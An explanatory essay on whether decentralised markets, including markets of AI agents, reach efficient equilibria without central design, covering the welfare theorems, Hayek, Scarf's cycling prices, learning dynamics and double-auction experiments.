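# Whether decentralised markets of autonomous agents reach good equilibria without central design

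## What it means for a market to settle on a good outcome without a designer

In a decentralised market, the participants decide for themselves what to buy, what to sell and at what price, and no one assigns the result. These participants, or agents, may be people, firms, organisms or computer programs. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that competition turns each person's pursuit of private gain to the common good, as if by an invisible hand. Critics have replied ever since that markets drift into monopoly, that trades harm bystanders and that the results are intolerably unequal, as *Welfare Economics* (1987) recounts in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics.

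The dispute mixes three questions. The first is whether prices and choices settle at all. The second is which equilibrium they settle at, since a market may have several. The third is whether that equilibrium is good, by what measure and for whom. The answers can differ. For example, prices may settle quickly at a level that suits only the sellers, or an excellent set of prices may exist that trading never reaches.

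### Two kinds of equilibrium

Suppose three students each own a copy of the same textbook and three others want one. The owners would accept no less than $3, $6 and $9 (their costs), and the buyers would pay at most $10, $8 and $5 (their values). At a price of $4, all three buyers want a copy but only one owner will sell. At $7, two buyers ($10 and $8) want a copy and two owners ($3 and $6) will sell. A competitive equilibrium is a price, or a list of prices when there are many goods, at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. Here any price between $6 and $8 qualifies.

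Surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, summed over all trades. At the equilibrium it is (10 + 8) − (3 + 6) = $9, and no other set of trades yields more. Suppose instead that there is no common price and the students meet in pairs, with the $10 buyer meeting the $9 owner, the $8 buyer meeting the $6 owner, and the $5 buyer meeting the $3 owner. Each pair gains by trading, and three books change hands instead of two, but the surplus is only 1 + 2 + 2 = $5. It is lower because a student who values a book at $5 ends up with one, while a student who values it at $9 sells theirs. Allocative efficiency, the surplus achieved as a share of the largest possible, is about 56%.

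In the textbook example, nobody sets the equilibrium price that the students respond to. When a few sellers choose their own prices, economists usually turn to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make, and each must charge either $5 or $3. Eight customers would each pay up to $6 for one unit, and four would each pay up to $4. They buy from the cheaper firm, and split equally between the two if the prices match.

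| | Firm B charges $5 | Firm B charges $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A charges $5 | A earns $20, B earns $20 | A earns $0, B earns $36 |
| Firm A charges $3 | A earns $36, B earns $0 | A earns $18, B earns $18 |

A earns more by charging $3 whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both charging $3 is the Nash equilibrium. The firms would prefer to both charge $5, which would earn them $40 in total instead of $36. Economists call a price held above the one-period Nash level supracompetitive. At $5, total surplus falls from $64 to $48 because the four customers who would pay only $4 don't buy, and the customers' part of the surplus falls from $28 to $8. Whether the $3 equilibrium is good therefore depends on whose gains one counts.

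### The first welfare theorem

According to the first welfare theorem, as stated in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal if all individuals and firms are selfish price takers. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative would make everyone better off; a common stricter wording is that no one can gain unless someone else loses. Most conceivable outcomes fail this test, and someone who chose an economy's production and consumption at random would have no chance of reaching an optimum.

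The proof is short for a simplified economy that contains only firms. Let p be the list of equilibrium prices, all of them positive. Let y be a firm's equilibrium production plan, with outputs positive and inputs negative, so that p·y is the firm's profit. Suppose there were other plans, z for each firm, that together would yield more of some good, or use less of some input, with nothing else worse. Since every price is positive, the z plans would be worth more in total than the y plans. At least one firm would then have p·z greater than p·y, so it could have earned more by switching. But in a competitive equilibrium each firm already earns as much as it can at those prices, so the better set of plans cannot exist.

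Three conditions do most of the work in the theorem:

- Price-taking. No agent is large enough to move the price. A seller who can raise it by holding back supply has a reason to do so, and some worthwhile trades then never happen.
- Complete markets. Everything that matters to anyone has a price, including goods for delivery at a later date or only in certain circumstances, such as an umbrella tomorrow if it rains.
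- No externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the choice or trade. The standard example is a factory whose smoke damages another factory downwind.

The proof fails in the smoke case because the downwind factory might do better under a different plan but cannot switch to it unless the upwind factory cuts its output. Arthur Pigou proposed a tax on the smoke equal to the harm that each extra unit of output causes. Ronald Coase proposed giving either factory a clear legal right to the air, so that the two could bargain to reach the best output, provided bargaining cost nothing. Both remedies change the rules and leave the factories to choose their own production.

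The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) adds stable preferences and equal access to information to the theorem's assumptions, and notes that the strict conditions never hold in practice. The theorem therefore serves as a benchmark, and its assumptions are a list of things to check when a market does badly.

### Reaching an equilibrium, and who gains from it

No step in the proof involves time. It starts with an economy already in equilibrium and compares that state with others. Whether an equilibrium exists is a separate question. In a paper read to the Econometric Society in December 1952, Arrow and Debreu proved two theorems that give very general conditions under which one does. Neither existence nor optimality explains how agents would reach an equilibrium. Convergence, meaning that the economy moves towards an equilibrium and then stays there, needs its own argument.

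In his 1975 lecture *The Stability of General Equilibrium*, the MIT economist Franklin Fisher stressed how much economists' advice depends on the missing argument that markets reach equilibrium. He saw little use in knowing how efficient an equilibrium would be "if there is no way to get there from here". Economists usually assume that each price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. Fisher asked whose behaviour this describes, since the theory assumes that everyone takes prices as given. The traditional answer is an imaginary auctioneer, who calls out prices, hears how much people want to buy and sell, and adjusts the prices until the two amounts match. Only then does anyone trade. Fisher called the auctioneer "at best an inconvenient fiction". The fiction is especially awkward for explaining decentralised markets, because an auctioneer who sets every price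 is a central authority. The adjustment rule also doesn't always work. The economist Herbert Scarf constructed a three-good economy in which prices circle and never settle.

Fisher recalled that an eminent economist dismissed the problem, saying that the economy was obviously stable and that, if it were not, economists were all wasting their time. He identified the economist as Milton Friedman in a later paper, which Uneasy Money's *Franklin Fisher on the Stability(?) of General Equilibrium* (2014) quotes at length. Fisher replied that even if the economy is stable, economists lack a convincing theory of why. He also argued that an equilibrium matters little if agents cannot reach it fairly quickly or stay in it, or if getting there does serious damage.

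Efficiency also does not determine how the gains are divided. In the textbook market, a price of $6.50 gives buyers $5 of the surplus and sellers $4, while a price of $7.50 gives buyers $3 and sellers $6. Both prices are competitive equilibria and yield the full $9. An economy can likewise be Pareto optimal while a few people own nearly everything, since any transfer to the rest would make the owners worse off. Surplus is also biased because it measures wants by willingness to pay. The student who would pay only $5 may need the book most and have the least money.

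Economists' standard response is the second welfare theorem. Under stricter conditions than the first theorem requires, almost any Pareto optimal outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if a government first redistributes purchasing power through lump-sum taxes and payments, which do not depend on what anyone does. Governments rarely know enough about individuals to set such taxes. Still, the theorem separates the decision about how much each person starts with from the decision about whether people may then trade freely.

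### Hayek on what prices convey

Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no one ever has all the facts needed to work out the best use of a society's resources, though he accepted that someone who had them could do it by logic. Much useful knowledge concerns passing local circumstances, such as an idle machine, surplus stock, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these things, but planners working from statistics do not, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

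Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, but they know very little about the rest of the economy and rely on prices to respond to changes in it. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source has failed. Users of tin do not need to know which. They see a higher price and use less. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. SFI Press' *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes a price in Hayek's account as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to respond to it.

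Hayek's claim differs from the welfare theorem. He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he regarded equilibrium analysis as only "a useful preliminary". He was impressed that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order, even as economic circumstances keep changing. His argument is persuasive about why a planner would struggle, but it is weaker as evidence that markets do well, since the tin story is an illustration and he offered no measure of how far real adjustments fall short. He also assumed that prices respond to shortages in a way that calms the disturbance instead of spreading it, which Fisher found unexplained. And a price reflects only the costs that buyers and sellers themselves bear, so the price of the factory's goods leaves out the damage downwind.

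Hayek's premise that local knowledge cannot be passed to a central planner may also be less secure than it was. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of a café chain. If only a manager can know neighbourhood tastes, total surplus is higher when the manager also owns the café's equipment, because ownership strengthens the incentive to learn about them. This matches Hayek's conclusion. If AI can turn the same knowledge into data that headquarters can own, local ownership loses this advantage, and central ownership produces more surplus when the gains from coordination are large relative to what a manager could achieve alone. The model is far simpler than a planned economy, but it suggests that Hayek's case depends partly on technology.

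### Three degrees of design

Hayek described the price system as something people had stumbled upon and learned to use. That may be right about prices in general, but it describes most particular markets poorly. The phrase "without a designer" also covers quite different arrangements, and the important distinction is between a market's rules and its results. The rules determine who may trade, what offers they may make, what they can see and how a trade is concluded.

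Sometimes a market's rules develop without a plan. Villagers may fall into the habit of trading on a certain day and haggling in a certain way, and among plants and animals evolution produces the rules. In other markets, someone writes the rules deliberately and leaves the agents free within them. A stock exchange, for example, decides how buy and sell orders are matched but not who should own which shares. Under central assignment, one party decides who gets what. The extreme case is a command economy, in which officials decide production and consumption in detail. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics objects on theoretical grounds that the officials would need "superhuman quantities of information" and that individuals and firms would have little incentive to do their part well.

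Some schemes fall between these. The socialist economist Oskar Lange proposed a Central Planning Board that would do only the auctioneer's job of announcing prices, while the managers of each enterprise chose their output as if they were maximising profit.

Most markets that people call unplanned operate within designed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes wide agreement that markets need property rights and legal institutions to enforce contracts, and even most libertarian thinkers accept that a minimal state must supply these. Courts also determine which markets can exist. In most countries, people cannot sell themselves into slavery because no court would uphold the contract. The German "ordoliberal" economists added that markets stay competitive only under laws against cartels and monopolies, though this is more controversial. Markets also rely on trust and the habit of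 keeping promises, which owe little to legislators, so a real market usually combines designed rules with norms that nobody designed.

Good rules may therefore explain a good result in such a market, so the result is not evidence that design is unnecessary. Comparisons with central assignment need similar care. The encyclopedia recommends comparing a reasonably well-functioning market with a reasonably well-functioning bureaucracy, without idealising either.

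### Why the question now extends to AI agents

Economists have begun to ask these questions about AI agents, which are programs that can shop, sell or negotiate for an owner with little supervision. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) use the welfare theorems as a benchmark to consider what happens when a program buys for a person but has an imperfect model of what that person wants. The person may end up with the wrong goods. Prices may also go wrong, because they respond to the programs' choices instead of people's wants. This second problem does not arise if each buyer is small relative to the market and the programs' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many programs favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, the mistakes no longer cancel, and prices lose the function Hayek valued, which is to convey information spread across many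 people. Hadfield and Koh also think there is too little evidence on how AI agents behave to assume that models of human traders will apply to them, and that small differences in behaviour could grow large once many agents interact. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that, on the current path, an economy of AI agents will emerge by accident, closely connected to the human one, unless people choose its rules deliberately.

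## Scarf's three-good economy, where prices circle and never settle

Léon Walras founded general equilibrium theory in the nineteenth century. According to an Econometric Society account of Arrow's work, he expected prices to rise where demand exceeded supply and fall elsewhere until the economy reached equilibrium. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for "groping", and usually assume that the imaginary auctioneer adjusts the prices.

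By 1960 economists had proved that tâtonnement reaches equilibrium in several special cases, and no one had found an economy in which it fails from every starting point. Scarf (1960) presented a class of such economies in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*. The simplest has only three consumers and three goods.

### Three consumers in a circle

Three consumers each own one unit of a different good and want that good and one other in equal amounts. Consumer 1 owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, consumer 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and consumer 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. For each consumer, an extra unit of one good is useless without a unit of the other, like a left shoe without a right one.

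Call the prices p₁, p₂ and p₃. Consumer 1 sells the unit of good 1 for p₁, and a pair of goods 1 and 2 costs p₁ + p₂, so consumer 1 can afford p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each. Consumer 3 likewise demands p₃/(p₁ + p₃) of good 1. Adding the two demands and subtracting the one unit that exists gives the excess demand for good 1, and the other two follow by moving round the circle:

- f₁ = p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)
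- f₂ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − p₃/(p₂ + p₃)
- f₃ = p₂/(p₂ + p₃) − p₁/(p₁ + p₃)

At equal prices, all three excess demands are zero, and each consumer ends up with half a unit of each good they want. This is the only equilibrium, apart from scaling every price by the same number, which doesn't change what anyone can afford.

Now suppose the auctioneer starts with prices of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 for goods 1, 2 and 3. Consumer 1 can afford 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545, of each of goods 1 and 2. Consumer 2 can afford 1/1.8, or about 0.556, of each of goods 2 and 3, and consumer 3 can afford 0.8/2, or 0.4, of each of goods 3 and 1. Total demand is therefore about 0.945 for good 1, 1.101 for good 2 and 0.956 for good 3. The supply of each good is 1, so the excess demands are about −0.055, 0.101 and −0.044.

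The auctioneer raises the price of good 2 and lowers the other two. If each price moves by a tenth of the good's excess demand, the new prices are about 1.195, 1.010 and 0.796. Good 1, the most expensive, is now slightly cheaper, which helps. But good 3, already the cheapest, has also become cheaper. It is in surplus despite its low price because consumer 3, who earns income only by selling it, is too poor to buy much of anything, including good 3.

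As the adjustment continues, good 2 becomes the dearest, then good 3, then good 1 again. The path passes through these three points in turn and returns to the first:

| Prices of goods 1, 2 and 3 | Excess demand, good 1 | Excess demand, good 2 | Excess demand, good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | −0.055 | 0.101 | −0.044 |
| 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 | −0.044 | −0.055 | 0.101 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.101 | −0.044 | −0.055 |

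To prove that the path closes, Scarf found two quantities that stay constant along it. He let each price change continuously at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good. The first constant is the sum of squared prices. Its rate of change is 2(p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃), and the sum in brackets is always zero because every consumer spends exactly what they earn (Walras's law). The second is the product p₁p₂p₃. Its rate of change is f₁p₂p₃ + f₂p₁p₃ + f₃p₁p₂, and substituting the formulas above reduces this to p₃(p₁ − p₂) + p₁(p₂ − p₃) + p₂(p₃ − p₁), where every term cancels.

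From the starting prices above, the sum of squares stays at 3.08 and the product at 0.96. Equal prices with the same sum of squares would each be about 1.013, and their product would be about 1.040, so the prices never become equal. They follow a closed loop around the equilibrium. If an auctioneer moves prices in separate steps, each step adds a little to the sum of squares, and the path drifts outwards, away from the equilibrium.

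When good 1 becomes more expensive, consumer 3 buys less of it, but consumer 1, who owns it, becomes richer and keeps more of it. At equal prices these two effects cancel exactly, so there is no negative feedback to bring the price back. Only the other two prices then influence the price of good 1, and they push it around the loop instead of towards equilibrium.

Taken literally, the story means that no one ever trades, because the auctioneer never finishes adjusting prices. Each consumer is left with a whole unit of one good and none of the good that complements it. The consumers therefore gain nothing from the existence of a unique, Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

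### When prices do settle

Scarf worried that readers would blame the instability on the odd features of this economy, such as goods that are useless apart and owners who each hold only one good. He therefore built a second class of examples, with smoother preferences and less extreme holdings, in which prices near the equilibrium move away from it but never fall to zero. Small changes to the numbers in these examples do not restore stability. He concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon", though he admitted it is hard to say exactly which markets are unstable.

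The most important case in which tâtonnement does work is gross substitutes. Goods are gross substitutes if raising the price of any one, with the other prices unchanged, increases demand for all the others. Block, Arrow and Hurwicz (1959) proved in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II* that prices in this case converge from any starting point.

When goods are gross substitutes, prices converge because the gap between the price that is highest relative to its equilibrium level and the one that is lowest keeps closing. If all the equilibrium prices were scaled up until they matched the current price of the relatively dearest good, the market for that good would balance, since only relative prices matter. At the actual prices, some other goods are cheaper than this, which draws demand away from the dearest good. It is therefore in surplus and its price falls. By the same reasoning,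 the good that is cheapest relative to equilibrium is in shortage and its price rises. Scarf's goods are not gross substitutes, because a higher price for good 2 makes consumer 1 want less of good 1 as well.

Prices also settle in a few other special cases, including economies with only two goods or a single consumer, but ordinary, sensible consumers don't guarantee this in general. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little individual rationality implies about a whole market. For any continuous pattern of excess demands that obeys Walras's law and depends only on relative prices, there is an economy of well-behaved consumers, no more of them than there are goods, that produces exactly this pattern wherever no price is close to zero. Tâtonnement follows excess demand, so almost any price movement, whether circling, wandering or settling, can occur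 in some such economy. Guaranteeing that prices settle therefore requires an extra assumption about preferences or about who owns what.

Otherwise, convergence has to come from a different adjustment rule. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, studied Scarf's economy and a two-good one and found that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one rule and stable under another. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) tests a rule called extratâtonnement on Scarf's economy. The auctioneer proposes a tentative price change, learns what demand would be at those prices, and uses that demand to adjust the original prices. Near the equilibrium, looking one step ahead makes prices spiral inward instead of circling. But this gives the auctioneer an extra task, which nobody would perform in a market without one.

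### Agents who do not know what the others want

Fisher objected that tâtonnement doesn't describe how any agent behaves. Game theorists instead start with agents who each adjust their own choices, and ask whether they reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied rules that let an agent respond to its own payoffs and to what everyone is currently doing, but not to the payoffs of others. This restriction, which they called uncoupledness, is close to Hayek's premise about local knowledge. They proved that no smooth rule of this kind leads to equilibrium in every game, even when each game has only one equilibrium. The result depends only on what the agents know, not on whether they are clever or selfish.

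One of their two proofs uses a game with three players who each choose between two options. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. They cannot all succeed, and in the only equilibrium each player picks either option with equal probability.

Suppose some uncoupled rule always leads to equilibrium, and player 3's payoffs change slightly so that in the new equilibrium player 1 picks the first option 52% of the time while the others stay at 50%. The rule must leave player 1 at 52% in this new game. Player 1's own payoffs and the behaviour it observes are the same in both games, so the rule must also leave it at 52% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. The same is true of the other two players, and a system in which no player's deviation corrects itself cannot be stable in the sense the proof requires. Scarf's prices have the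 same defect at equilibrium, which is probably why the two results seem similar.

Hart and Mas-Colell point to a parallel result for prices. Donald Saari and Carl Simon showed in 1978 that no rule guarantees convergence in general if its adjustment of each price ignores conditions in the markets for other goods.

The theorem still allows uncoupled rules to reach equilibrium in some settings. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games in which such rules converge, such as two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Uncoupled rules can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which agents' choices are coordinated as if by a shared signal like a traffic light. The 2003 theorem also covers only rules that respond to the present. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), by the same pair, showed that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two periods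 will, with probability one, eventually reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. These agents are searching for the equilibrium, and the result puts no limit on how long the search takes.

Whether the impossibility or its exceptions matter more depends on which games agents are likely to face. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) finds that, when there are many players, a simple rule reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomises in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. This is encouraging, though real markets are not games drawn at random. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) studied the harder case in which every player must randomise. They gave agents extra memory, which can serve to forecast payoffs, and proved that for almost any equilibrium of this kind,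 some uncoupled rule leads to it from nearby starting points. But they also constructed pairs of games for which no single rule can be stable at both equilibria. The rule therefore has to suit the game, and agents who do not know each other's payoffs may not know which game they are playing.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

Computer scientists have a separate reason for doubt. Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even with two players, in the sense that an efficient method would also solve every problem in a class called PPAD. Each of these problems has a solution, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. *Tractable General Equilibrium* cites a 2010 result by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that finding competitive equilibria of general exchange economies is intractable in the same sense.

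This applies to markets because a computer can simulate them. If simple agents always reached equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, simulating them would be a fast way to compute equilibria, which nobody has found. So unless every problem in PPAD is easy, which few computer scientists believe, some economies have equilibria that no market of simple agents will find quickly. This argument concerns the worst case, and such cases may be rare. The same work reports fast convergence of extratâtonnement in simulated exchange economies with 500 or 1,000 goods and up to 1,000 consumers.

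*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) made a stronger claim, that in some games no process of any kind leads to equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) has since narrowed it. The 2022 proof relies on a game with exact numerical coincidences in its payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, there is a process that always works. The simplest example is to head straight for a particular equilibrium, but this requires having already solved the game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every process that always works has this flaw, meaning that even a single step takes too much computation. They have proved this for two families of processes, but the general conjecture is open.

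### Two rules for investing firms

However, some results prove that simple agents do reach a competitive equilibrium under certain conditions, and those conditions are as important as the conclusions.

*Learning in Markets* (Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2021) studied firms that repeatedly decide how much to invest in producing several goods, as cryptocurrency miners do when they divide their computing power between coins. It modelled this as a Fisher market, in which each participant has a fixed budget and the price of a good equals the total spending on it. The firms follow a rule called proportional response. Each firm receives a share of each good in proportion to its spending on it, and in the next round divides its spending between the goods in proportion to the value it has just received from each. A firm spends its whole budget if the total value it received exceeds the budget,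 and otherwise spends only as much as it received.

For example, suppose firms A and B have $10 each per round. The whole supply of good X is worth $60 to A and $20 to B, and the whole supply of good Y is worth $20 to A and $60 to B. In the first round, both spend $5 on each good and get half of each. A receives $30 of value from X and $10 from Y, so it next spends $7.50 on X and $2.50 on Y, while B does the reverse. In the third round, A spends $9 on X and $1 on Y. The total value the firms receive rises from $80 to $100 to $112, and approaches the maximum of $120 as each firm specialises in the good it values more.

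Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras proved that this process reaches a competitive equilibrium from any start in which every firm spends something on every good. They showed that the firms, without intending to, together descend a single bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is the equilibrium. Scarf's economy has no such function for prices to descend.

The same work shows how prices can behave when firms take account of their own effect on them. Two identical firms sell a good that costs $1 per unit to make, and customers always spend $1 in total on it. Each firm uses gradient ascent, changing its output in the direction that raises its profit, by an amount proportional to how steeply profit rises. If each produces x, the next output is x + η(1/(4x) − 1), where η sets the step size. The equilibrium output is 0.25. With η = 0.75 and a start at 0.30, output goes to 0.18, 0.50, 0.12, 0.88 and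 0.35. Both firms cut back, the price jumps, both expand too far and the price collapses. At this step size the sequence is chaotic in the mathematical sense, and almost identical starting outputs can lead to quite different outputs later.

The two results differ in more than greed, so the paper's title is too simple when it says that greed leads to chaos while following the price is right. The chaos depends on large steps, and in this example output near the equilibrium settles if η is below 0.5. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras reply that impatient firms will take large steps and that the step needed for chaos shrinks as the number of firms grows. This is a fair point, but it is not a proof about small steps. Proportional response depends on firms ignoring their influence on prices. Firm A, for example, ends up paying $10 for good X when no one else is bidding for it, though it could have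 bought all of it for a cent. The rule plausibly describes behaviour only where each budget is tiny compared with the price of any good, and there the analysis shows that a firm would gain little by deviating.

Cheung, Cole and Tao (2025), in *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets*, proved that a generalised version of the rule converges in Fisher markets whenever goods are gross substitutes. In economies like Scarf's, where incomes depend on prices, a slower version also converges, but again only if goods are gross substitutes.

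### Bargaining without a common price

Proportional response still assumes that everyone faces the same price for a good. Many markets have no such price, such as those for used cars or for financial contracts that banks negotiate privately. In *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks*, Lock, Evans and colleagues (2024) modelled agents who see only their own trading partners' offers. Each possible trade has a buyer's offer and a seller's offer. At each turn, one randomly chosen agent works out which trades it wants at the offers it faces, and matches those offers. On every other trade, it offers one step less than the seller is asking, or asks one step more than the buyer is offering. When no agent wants to change its offers, the trades with matching offers go ahead.

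Suppose a buyer values a textbook at $8, the owner would accept $3, and the owner starts by asking $10. The buyer counters with $9 and the owner agrees, but offers aren't binding until the process ends. Since $9 is still too much for the buyer, the buyer offers $8 on the next turn. The owner matches that and they trade. If the offers had started at $1, they would have risen to $3 and stopped. Both prices are competitive equilibria, and the starting offer determines who gets the surplus.

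Lock and colleagues assumed full substitutability, a version of gross substitutes for agents who may both buy and sell. They proved that the process ends with probability one in sparse networks, roughly those that one can keep splitting into separate parts by removing at most two trades at a time. They did not need full substitutability for tree-shaped networks. They also simulated networks of buyers, sellers and intermediaries, running each set-up 100 times. Bargaining settled even in networks the proof did not cover, and far sooner than the proof guarantees. They conjectured that bargaining would always settle.

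In *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (2026), Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, give a counterexample with only two agents and four possible trades between them. Both agents have fully substitutable preferences, so an equilibrium exists, but their offers cycle through four states forever. Prices always stay within one step of competitive equilibrium prices, but the trades on which the offers match yield the largest possible surplus in two of the four states and none in the other two. Allocative efficiency averages 50%, and making the price steps smaller does not improve it.

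Finding the right prices and agreeing on the right trades are therefore separate problems. Finster and colleagues proved that in any network with fully substitutable preferences, offers come close to equilibrium prices with high probability, and stay about as close as the step size allows. The second problem has a solution in networks that can be split by removing up to three trades at a time, or when every agent's cost for each sale doesn't depend on its other trades. If bargaining ends and the steps are small enough, the trades are efficient.

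### What the theorems imply for real markets

Real markets differ greatly from these models because preferences change, agents come and go, people trade before prices have settled, and they try to anticipate each other instead of reacting to the latest offer. Scarf saw several possible interpretations of his examples. Real economies may have such cycles, which may contribute to booms and recessions. The adjustment rule may be wrong because it leaves out saving and interest. Or people's wants may be more alike, and goods less dependent on each other, than in his examples.

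There is some evidence on the second reading. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) describes an experiment in which traders exchanged goods in a version of Scarf's economy through a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers. There was no imaginary auctioneer, and trades took place out of equilibrium. Average prices still orbited from one trading period to the next, in the direction the model predicts, and they converged in the versions where it predicts convergence. Within a single period the pattern was weak. The cycle is therefore not just a product of assuming an auctioneer, although laboratory markets for a single good, the subject of the next section, usually settle.

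The impossibility results concern what no rule can do in every case, so a particular market may still be stable. They do rule out the general argument that a market must reach equilibrium because its participants are sensible and free to trade. The positive results are also conditional, and their conditions suggest more specific questions about a particular market. Are the goods mostly substitutes, or do people need them in combination? Do sellers' incomes depend heavily on the price of what they sell? Are the agents small enough to ignore their effect on prices, and do they adjust in small steps?

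Even when a market can reach a good equilibrium, it needs time to get there. Lock and colleagues let simulated markets settle, then changed some agents' values. When they did this to a quarter of the agents, roughly half of the others had to revise their offers too. The markets settled faster than they had the first time, but nothing else changed while they did so. If each new shock arrives before the market has adjusted to the last one, prices may mostly be moving towards equilibria they never reach.

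## The double auction, with human, random and AI traders

Laboratory markets for a single good usually settle near equilibrium when they run as continuous double auctions. In these auctions, buyers and sellers both make public offers and can accept one at any time. Most large stock and commodity exchanges use some version of these rules. Economists have tested the rules with students, with programs that bid at random and, more recently, with LLM agents, which use a large language model to decide what to bid. The traders have varied much more than the rules, so the experiments help to separate the effects of the two.

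### How the auction works

The standing bid is the highest price any buyer is currently offering, and the standing ask is the lowest price any seller is asking. The gap between them is the spread.

Suppose the standing bid is $1.60 and the standing ask is $2.40. A buyer who offers $1.80 narrows the spread, and $1.80 becomes the standing bid. A seller then asks $2.10. If another buyer offers $2.10 or more, the two trade immediately at the standing ask of $2.10. A seller can likewise trade at the standing bid by asking that price or less. Although someone designed these rules, no central authority decides who trades or at what price.

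Experiments with students around 1960 and with LLM agents in 2026 used the same simple market. It has 11 buyers, whose values for a unit of the good run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and 11 sellers, whose costs take the same 11 values. At a price of $2.00, the six buyers with values of $2.00 or more want to buy and the six sellers with costs of $2.00 or less want to sell, so $2.00 is the competitive equilibrium price. These buyers' values total $15.75 and these sellers' costs total $8.25, so the surplus is $7.50, the largest possible. The $2.00 buyer and the $2.00 seller add nothing to this surplus, so five trades can be enough for full efficiency.

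Missed trades lower efficiency by different amounts. If the $2.25 buyer and the $1.75 seller are still holding out when the market closes, the market loses $0.50 and efficiency is 93%. If the $3.25 buyer and the $0.75 seller miss out instead, efficiency is 67%.

Trades between the wrong buyers and sellers also lower efficiency. In the earlier textbook example, suppose the $0.75 seller accepts an early bid of $1.10 from the $1.50 buyer, and the $2.25 buyer ends up with nothing. The unit has gone to someone who values it $0.75 less, so efficiency is 90%. At $2.00, the $1.50 buyer would have refused to trade. Prices scattered far from equilibrium can therefore reduce total surplus as well as shift it between traders.

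### Smith's classroom markets

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported ten classroom markets, mostly with undergraduates. Each student received a card with a private value or cost. Anyone could raise a hand and shout an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The pair then dropped out until the next round. A round lasted five to ten minutes and ended with a call for final offers. Everyone then started again with the same card.

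To measure whether prices settled, Smith calculated their standard deviation around the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price. In the market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, it was 11.8%, or about 24 cents, in the first round. It was then 8.1%, 5.2%, 5.5% and finally 3.5%, or 7 cents. The average price moved from $1.80 to $2.03.

Smith did not report efficiency, but he counted who traded. In the fifth round, six trades took place, none involving a buyer with a value below $2.00 or a seller with a cost above $2.00, so the surplus must have been the full $7.50. In the fourth round, all six buyers with values of at least $2.00 and all six sellers with costs of at most $2.00 traded, but so did one buyer with a value of $1.75 or less and one seller with a cost of $2.25 or more. These two reduced the surplus to at most $7.00, or 93% of the maximum.

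The public offers seem to matter. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, describes an earlier experiment by E. H. Chamberlin in which students walked around and haggled in pairs. Prices were volatile, and the students captured only part of the surplus.

Two of Smith's markets did not settle at equilibrium. In one, every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was the equilibrium price, and prices stayed about $0.20 above it. Sellers made no profit at $3.10, and Smith was not paying them to trade. He later tried the same market with real profits and a bonus of about five cents for trading, and in the third round every trade was at $3.10.

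The other market resembled the rest, except that only sellers could make offers. They began by asking high prices, and five buyers accepted before competition brought prices down. Having overpaid, these buyers refused high offers from then on, and the average price stayed below equilibrium for the next three rounds. When Smith let buyers make offers too, prices moved towards equilibrium immediately.

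Smith kept values and costs fixed from round to round so that prices had time to settle, but in real markets they rarely stay fixed that long. When he raised demand in the market that had settled fastest, prices rose past the new equilibrium, and two sellers sold even though their costs were above the new equilibrium price. His buyers also could not resell what they bought, and bubbles often form in markets where people can resell assets.

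### Traders that bid at random

Smith's students could watch, remember and learn. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much the auction depends on these abilities by replacing people with "zero-intelligence" programs that make offers at random.

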